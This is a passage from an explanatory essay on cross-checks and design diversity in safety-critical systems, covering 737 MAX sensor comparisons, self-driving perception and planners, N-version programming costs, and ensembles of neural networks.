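The FAA considered the last case very unlikely, because both vanes would have to suffer the same damage simultaneously. That is reasonable for bird strikes but weaker for ice, which can affect both vanes in the same cloud. The A321's recorder showed its frozen sensors at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees, close enough to pass the 737 MAX comparison easily. The FAA had reported in a May 2020 directive that ice could immobilise the vanes on the Boeing 727. If both vanes froze at an ordinary climbing angle, MCAS would probably stay inactive, which the FAA regards as safe, but it could activate if they stuck at a high angle.

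For that reason the other changes to MCAS matter as much as the comparison. The new software lets MCAS activate only once each time the sensors report a high angle of attack, and limits how far it can move the stabiliser, so that pilots can still control the aircraft with the control column alone. These limits work even when both sensors are wrong, however often that happens.

Boeing had also intended every 737 MAX to display a warning when the sensors disagreed, but it mistakenly linked the warning to an optional gauge. The warning therefore worked only on aircraft whose buyers had chosen the gauge, which Boeing discovered after the aircraft had entered service. A regulator that requires a cross-check needs evidence that the check works in the delivered product as well as in the design.

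Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes a newer check, in which five software monitors compare the behaviour of each sensor's vane with what it should do at that stage of flight. At take-off, for instance, a working vane briefly turns to a high angle as the nose rises. Because this check does not use the other sensor, it could in principle detect two vanes that had failed in the same way.

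Boeing says that its engineers found every sensor failure in several million flight records and that the monitors would have caught them all, but it does not give the number of failures. By the 3/p rule, 30 failures without a miss would support a miss rate below 10%, while 3,000 would support one below 0.1%. The claim is also limited to failures that the engineers could recognise in the records, and it does not cover false alarms.

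AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* reports that the FAA has certified the first model with the new system. According to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), US law requires newly built 737 MAX aircraft to have the upgrade or an equivalent one year after that approval, and the whole fleet to have it after three years. AVweb gives the deadlines as October 2027 and October 2029.

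### Learned systems on the road

For self-driving cars, the main public evidence about subsystem diversity consists of company claims. Mobileye, for example, claims that validating its camera and radar-lidar subsystems separately cuts the data it needs from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands. Testing that claim requires a count of how often both subsystems are wrong at once, and no regulator or accident investigator appears to have published one.

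The available measurements, including those of Gottschalk and colleagues, come from image-recognition networks, and most of the estimated error correlations were between 0.2 and 0.75. A camera and a radar rely on different physics, so their errors may overlap much less, but the claim holds only if they overlap very little. If two subsystems each fail once in 10,000 hours, a correlation of 0.001 would make both fail together about once in nine million hours, 11 times as often as if their failures were independent.

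Using two channels also reduces the testing needed for only one kind of error. A car that brakes when either subsystem reports an obstacle also brakes for every false report. If the car is allowed one false emergency stop in a million hours, each subsystem can cause at most about one in two million. Under the 3/p rule, each subsystem must run for six million hours without a false stop to show this. If the car brakes only when both subsystems report an obstacle, the long test is needed for missed obstacles instead.

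Separate perception does not protect a car against a bad decision about where to drive, so some systems run two planners (the parts that choose the car's path). Nvidia, which supplies driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, describes a learned system that goes from sensor data to driving decisions, with a conventional software system running in parallel as a safeguard. Engineers wrote the conventional system's rules, while the learned system derived its behaviour from data. Nvidia's account describes the intended design. To judge the benefit, an outsider would need to know how often the conventional system overruled the learned one and how often it was right to do so.

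In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) considered what happens when designers put a learned function into two similar arrangements already established in aviation. In the first, a monitor blocks invalid outputs from a more complex function. Designers can develop the monitor to the most demanding of aviation's five assurance levels and the complex function to a lower one, so the safety case rests mainly on the monitor. But a learned function's output can be within the permitted range and still be unsafe, and a monitor sophisticated enough to detect this is harder to verify.

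In the second arrangement, a backup takes over when the main function detects its own failure. Fenn and colleagues found limited evidence that learned functions can reliably detect their own failures. For example, a learned planner that steers towards a barrier with high confidence would not hand over to its backup.

Either arrangement can also repeat the A321's problem. If both planners receive the same list of detected objects and a pedestrian is missing from it, neither will avoid that pedestrian. A builder who claims credit for two planners therefore has to show where their inputs come from, including any shared sensor or perception network.

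### Why accident reports give no rate of benefit

Accident reports show that identical software can stop two units within a fraction of a second, and that two frozen sensors can cause a computer to reject a correct one. But a supervisor cannot use these cases to calculate how many accidents cross-checks prevent.

Accident reports can make cross-checks look much less effective than they are, because successful cross-checks seldom lead to a published report. A computer rejects a faulty sensor, the flight continues, and a technician replaces the part. If sensors fail 1,000 times across a fleet and cross-checks deal safely with 999 of those failures, the public may read only about the remaining one.

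Airlines hold some of the missing data, but it is hard to combine. During the A321 investigation, the BFU received several analyses of how often individual sensors had frozen. The analyses used different methods, which the BFU did not fully know, and it had not yet estimated the probability of a similar incident when it published its interim report.

Coincident failures are also so rare that even a long record gives only a loose limit on their rate. If a fleet flew 100 million hours without one, the 3/p rule would support a rate below about one in 33 million hours, assuming the sensors, software and operating conditions stayed the same throughout. The A320 family had been in service for more than 35 years when the JetBlue event occurred, but most of that experience came before the software update.

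A low accident rate doesn't show what caused it. Manufacturers develop critical flight controls to the strictest standards, regulators examine them closely, and pilots train for their failures. If these systems fail less often than a single-channel factory controller, much of the difference may come from that extra care. When the FAA required the sensor comparison on the 737 MAX, it also required limits on MCAS, rerouted wiring, sensor tests and pilot training, so a good safety record since then could not be credited to any one of these changes.

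Engineers could better isolate the effect of a cross-check by replaying recorded faults through a system with the check on and then off, and counting the dangerous outputs it stops and the unnecessary shutdowns it causes. They would still need a complete set of faults, and a replay cannot fully reproduce how a pilot or a car would have reacted to a different output.

*AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, urges authorities to make companies report safety-relevant incidents involving automated vehicles. These would include disengagements of the driving system during tests, and the forum suggests that near misses may be useful too. Companies would also report total distances and driving environments so that regulators could calculate incident rates for whole vehicles. To estimate the effect of a cross-check, regulators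 would also need each channel's output before an incident and a sample of disagreements that ended safely.

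## What diversity costs

A builder who adds a second channel has to develop, run and maintain it, and pay for the part that compares the two. Most published cost figures concern ordinary software. Jean-Claude Laprie and colleagues estimated in 1990 that three separately developed versions cost about 2.25 times as much as one, with a range of roughly 1.8 to 2.7. In a university lecture, *Software Design Techniques*, Johnson says that costs make systems with more than two versions very uncommon.

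### Development and upkeep

Three versions cost less than three times as much as one because the teams share some of the work. Littlewood and colleagues point out that every team must write its own code, but the builder specifies the requirements only once. If the shared work makes up 40% of the cost of one version, for example, three versions cost 0.4 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.2 times as much as one. The specification may cost more than it would for a single version, because any ambiguity in it can make two correct versions disagree.

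Having several versions can make testing less work. In "back-to-back" testing, engineers run the versions on the same inputs and investigate every difference, so they don't need to work out the right answers beforehand. Bishop (1995) reports in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that this method found 31 of 33 distinct faults in three programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. On programs written to Knight and Leveson's anti-missile specification, it found 18 of 27 faults, as many as more laborious methods did. Back-to-back testing cannot find a mistake that produces the same wrong output in every version, so builders still need other tests.

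Coordination uses up some of the savings. Project leaders have to answer each team's questions without passing on another team's ideas. According to Bishop, each team in a NASA experiment with 20 versions asked an average of 150 questions. In a later experiment, teams asked only 11 each. Every correction to the specification must also reach every team. In the UCLA study that used six programming languages, the programs shared only two specification-related faults, which Bishop traces to illegible text and a failure to act on a specification change.

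Keeping teams apart can also weaken other protections. Boeing decided against separately written software for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers. Littlewood and colleagues describe that communication as an important defence against errors in the requirements, which all the separate teams would have implemented.

These costs continue after release. A builder who updates each of three channels monthly has 36 releases a year to check, and each creates a combination that earlier joint tests did not cover.

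### Running and comparing the channels

Three models of equal size need about three times as much computing as one. Their delays add up if they run one after another, and even if they run in parallel, the system has to wait for the slowest. Suppose three detectors take 30, 40 and 60 milliseconds. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 1.8 metres before the last result if they run in parallel, and 3.9 metres if they run one after another on a single processor.

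Comparing models' outputs requires a definition of agreement. In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*, Wen, Mendonça and colleagues ran three object detectors in a simulated car. Two detectors agreed if they gave an object the same label and their boxes overlapped by more than 80% of the total area they covered. Two boxes of the same size, each 100 pixels wide, fail this strict test if one is shifted 12 pixels sideways, because they share 88 pixels of a combined width of 112. When no two detectors agreed, the voter gave no output and the car did not update its speed or acceleration. A car approaching a stopped lorry could keep going because its detectors disagreed about exactly where the lorry was.

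Correct programs can disagree when a decision has more than one right answer. Bishop gives the example of two trains approaching a junction, where the signalling system can safely stop either one and let the other pass. Voting on each signal separately doesn't solve this, because the signals must be consistent with one another. Designers can make the programs compare results at agreed points before each important decision, but then every team has to structure its program around those points, which may make the programs more alike.

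A more refined voting rule takes more work to set up. Gao and colleagues chose the weights for their traffic-sign networks by rating how likely and how harmful each kind of misreading was. They note that there is no standard procedure for this. They also asked ChatGPT to assign the weights, but the results were worse. A builder who retrains one of the networks may have to redo the ratings, because the weights reflect the mistakes that the old network made.

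The voter that compares the channels' outputs can also fail, although Wen and colleagues assumed it never does. If two channels fail together once in 100 million trials but the voter gives a wrong result once in a million, the system fails about once in a million, and improving the channels further barely helps. Switching to a backup poses a similar difficulty. *AFTI/F-16 flight test results and lessons* concerns an experimental fighter with limited natural stability. The aircraft's designers had to trade the simplicity of a dissimilar backup against its capability, because the aircraft needed the same protection against dangerous manoeuvres while control passed to the backup.

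If people settle the disagreements, the builder also pays for their time. In the earlier example of two models with independent 1% error rates, 1,980 of 100,000 yes-or-no cases go to a reviewer. A reviewer who is always right corrects 990 of the first model's errors, and in the other 990 cases the first model was already right. If the two models are instead wrong together on 0.5% of cases, 1,000 reviews correct 500 errors. Each correction takes two reviews either way, but reviewers correct fewer errors when the models' errors overlap, while the second model costs just as much to build and run.

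### Splitting the data

A builder with one data set can train two models on separate halves of it. This requires no new data but makes both models less accurate. Suppose, for example, that a model's error rate is proportional to n^(−0.3), where n is the number of training examples. Halving n then multiplies the error rate by 2^0.3, or about 1.23, so a model that would have been wrong on 1% of inputs is wrong on about 1.23%.

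If two such models failed independently, both would fail on 0.015% of inputs (0.0123 × 0.0123), about 66 times less often than the single model trained on everything. If the second model fails on 40% of the inputs where the first fails, both fail on 0.49% of inputs, about half as often as the single model.

The last two rows of the table use overlaps from Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments on photographs. When two networks were trained on separate images, the second failed on 77% of the images that the first got wrong, compared with 81% when they were trained on the same images.

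| How the builder uses the data | Each model fails on | Second fails in this share of first's failures | Both fail on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, all the data | 1% | No second model | 1% (one model) |
| Two models, half each, independent | 1.23% | 1.23% | 0.015% |
| Two models, half each | 1.23% | 40% | 0.49% |
| Two models, half each, overlap as measured | 1.23% | 77% | 0.95% |
| Two models, all the data each, overlap as measured | 1% | 81% | 0.81% |

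Given the measured overlaps, splitting the data is worse than training both models on all of it, because the loss of accuracy outweighs the small drop in overlap. The overlaps come from small networks with high error rates and may not apply to a better pair. Still, they suggest that a rule requiring separate training sets could make a system less safe if builders comply by dividing the data they already have.

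The calculation also assumes that the system fails only when both models fail. This holds if either model can trigger braking, but that arrangement causes more false alarms. If both models had to detect an object before the car braked, the pair with 40% overlap would miss 1.97% of objects, twice as many as the undivided model.

If the overlap really is as low as 40%, splitting the data between two models reduces failures from 1% to 0.49%. A single model would need more than ten times as many examples to achieve the same reduction. With a second data set of the same size, two models, each trained on its own full set, would both fail on 0.4% of inputs at the same overlap, compared with 0.81% for one model trained on both sets.

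### One better version

The main objection to diversity is that the same money might do more if spent on one version. *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), a researcher's blog post, argues that separate versions improve reliability far too little to be cost-effective compared with other forms of fault tolerance. The post cites a 2001 article in which the computer scientist Lui Sha asked whether a fixed amount of time and money should go into one implementation or three that vote, and concluded that it should almost always go into one.

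Diversity looks better when extra spending on a single version would improve it little. Suppose a builder splits the budget equally between two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. If halving the budget doubles a channel's failure rate, the pair is safer than one fully funded channel only if the second channel fails in less than half of the cases where the first fails. If halving the budget raises the failure rate by only 23%, as in the data example, the pair is safer as long as the second channel fails in less than 81% of those cases.

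Software testing often reaches a point of diminishing returns, because frequent faults show up early and the remaining ones take longer to find and matter less individually. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. They also cite an experiment in which a second version took over when a check rejected the main version's result, which masked about 70% of the failures. The main version alone would have to be more than three times as reliable to match that. The second version did not need all the functions of the first, so it may have cost less.

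In a 1997 article, the software researcher Les Hatton argued for developing several versions of a program on grounds of cost. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) summarises his case. He concluded that three versions of ordinary quality with a majority vote would be more reliable than one state-of-the-art version developed with the same effort, even though the three versions' failures overlap. He added that the advantage would grow as the required reliability rose.

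They checked the second claim against two experiments. They removed the worst programs from Knight and Leveson's data to imitate a better development process. In the experiment led by David Eckhardt of NASA, they compared six simulated conditions, some with failed sensors, in which the programs' failure rates differed widely. The table shows some of their results.

| Programs and conditions | One version, failures per million inputs | Vote of three, failures per million | Improvement |
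|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, all 27 programs | About 700 | 37 | 19 times |
| Without the 4 worst | 191 | 26 | 7 times |
| Without the 12 worst | 31 | 1.3 | 25 times |
| NASA, condition with fewest failures | 38 | 18 | 2 times |
| NASA, a condition with more failures | 6,387 | 100 | 64 times |
| NASA, condition with most failures | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 times |

Knight and Leveson's data mostly support Hatton, although the improvement fell before it rose. The NASA data suggest the opposite. In the four conditions where single versions failed least, voting reduced failures only two- to fivefold. To match the vote, a builder would need a single version 19 times more reliable in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but only twice as reliable in the NASA condition with the fewest failures. Littlewood and colleagues accept that neither experiment was designed to study this question. They conclude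 that nobody can tell in advance which trend a project will follow, so Hatton's general claim is not trustworthy.

Bishop compares using one version of a program with using three that vote, based on the chance that a version has no faults. He assumes pessimistically that any two faulty versions share a fault that defeats the vote. If each version has a 50% chance of being fault-free, three versions are no safer than one. At 90%, using three versions cuts the risk by a factor of about three, and at 99% by a factor of about 30. On this argument, diversity adds most to software that is already good, so a builder cannot use it as a substitute for careful development. Bishop also points out that the money for extra versions could instead pay for more testing and analysis of a single version.

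Some of the money for extra versions might be better spent on the requirements. In a project that Bishop took part in, teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection program. Back-to-back testing found no coding or design errors. All the faults came from omissions and ambiguities in the specification, and two of them appeared in two versions. The extra teams helped expose those weaknesses, but three programs cannot protect a plant if their shared specification is wrong. Bishop therefore suggests considering diversity at a higher level, such as a second protection system that works differently.

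Running identical copies of the same software is another cheap alternative. Littlewood and colleagues report that in records from Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, two copies running slightly out of step survived 82% of software-caused failures. Many of those failures needed a particular combination of internal conditions, which seldom occurred on both machines at once. A frozen image classifier usually has no such changing internal state, so most builders of learned systems probably cannot save money this way.

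### Groups of networks and one larger network

The alternative to a group of neural networks is often a single larger one. In *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* (2020), Dan Kondratyuk and colleagues found that a group of image classifiers could be more accurate than one large classifier while using less computation. But in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Taiga Abe and colleagues found that one larger network could match a group's accuracy, uncertainty estimates and performance on unfamiliar data.

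Pushing networks to differ can also make a group worse. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), Abe and colleagues studied nearly 600 groups of networks and found that encouraging disagreement helped groups of small networks but harmed groups of large ones. Large networks are right on most inputs, so pressure to disagree tends to make some of them wrong where all had been right. Gottschalk and colleagues found similar harm in letter recognition when they heavily penalized shared errors.

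Feldt (1998) tested the theory behind forced diversity on ordinary software. He used genetic programming, which generates programs by repeatedly varying and selecting them, to produce 435 versions of a controller for an aircraft braking system. Theorems show that making design decisions as different as possible minimises coincident failures if the alternatives are equally good and failures under different decisions are independent. The independence condition held for 74% of test cases on average, but the alternatives were never equally good. More diversity therefore does not guarantee fewer coincident failures.

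### What a better single model does not supply

Studies of average accuracy don't measure whether a cross-check catches the errors that remain or keeps the system working when a model breaks. If a builder improves a single model from one failure in 10,000 trials to one in 20,000, the system still has no way to catch the remaining failures. Wen and colleagues corrupted the parameters of object detectors and found that a single corrupted detector could greatly affect a simulated car's collision rate in up to 90% of the scenarios they analysed. With three detectors, the system could tolerate one corrupted model. A larger network would be just as exposed to this damage as a small one, and Wen and colleagues add that it may need more computing power than a car can provide.

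A second channel also produces evidence that a better single model does not, such as a log of disagreements that can show when conditions have changed. The second channel can be a simple checker instead of another large network. A simple checker can be much cheaper to build, and Littlewood and Rushby's argument makes its contribution easier to justify. The case for paying for a full second model is strongest where no simple checker can do the job, such as recognising a pedestrian.

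Builders may not be able to offset the cost of diversity by cutting other assurance work. According to Littlewood and colleagues, civil aviation guidelines let a company offer diversity in place of some standard assurance practices, but only if it demonstrates the specific benefit it claims. Airbus used diverse software in the A320, A330 and A340 families without relying on it for certification, so it did the usual assurance work as well.

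### Who can pay

Large companies can spread the cost of a second channel over many products. Gottschalk and colleagues' estimate for labelling test images comes to about €0.80 per camera frame. Labelling the 52 million frames they calculated for two independent subsystems would cost about €42 million, which is €42 per car for a maker that sells a million cars and €42,000 per car for one that sells a thousand. If the subsystems' failures had a correlation of even 0.01, the cost would rise to about €30 billion, which no maker could easily afford.

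Diversity also takes staff. *N-Version Programming*, a guide to the method, notes that it needs several design teams, so an individual or a small team cannot adopt it on their own. Coding agents have weakened this constraint for ordinary programs. Ron and colleagues used them to produce 48 usable versions, although many of those versions failed on the same inputs. Agents do not make it cheaper to drive a second fleet through snow, follow up thousands of patients or fit a radar next to a camera. A builder on a small budget will therefore be drawn to varying the code, even where most of the risk of coincident failure comes from shared data or a shared sensor.

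A small developer can buy a second model instead of training one. The cheapest offers may come from companies that have adapted the same publicly available base model, in which case their models inherit the same weaknesses. Sellers may not disclose the base, and buyers without their own test data cannot easily measure how much the models' errors overlap. Where only one or two companies sell suitable data, such as labelled scans of a rare disease, even models with different bases may have learned from the same examples.

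A general requirement for two differently trained models could make models less diverse across the industry. If the cost drives small developers out of a market, the remaining systems will come from fewer companies, and their models may have more in common. A regulator could reduce the burden by accepting a simple checker where one is adequate, or by paying for a shared collection of test cases that developers may not use for training. A small company could use those cases to measure how often its own model and a second model fail together before buying the second.
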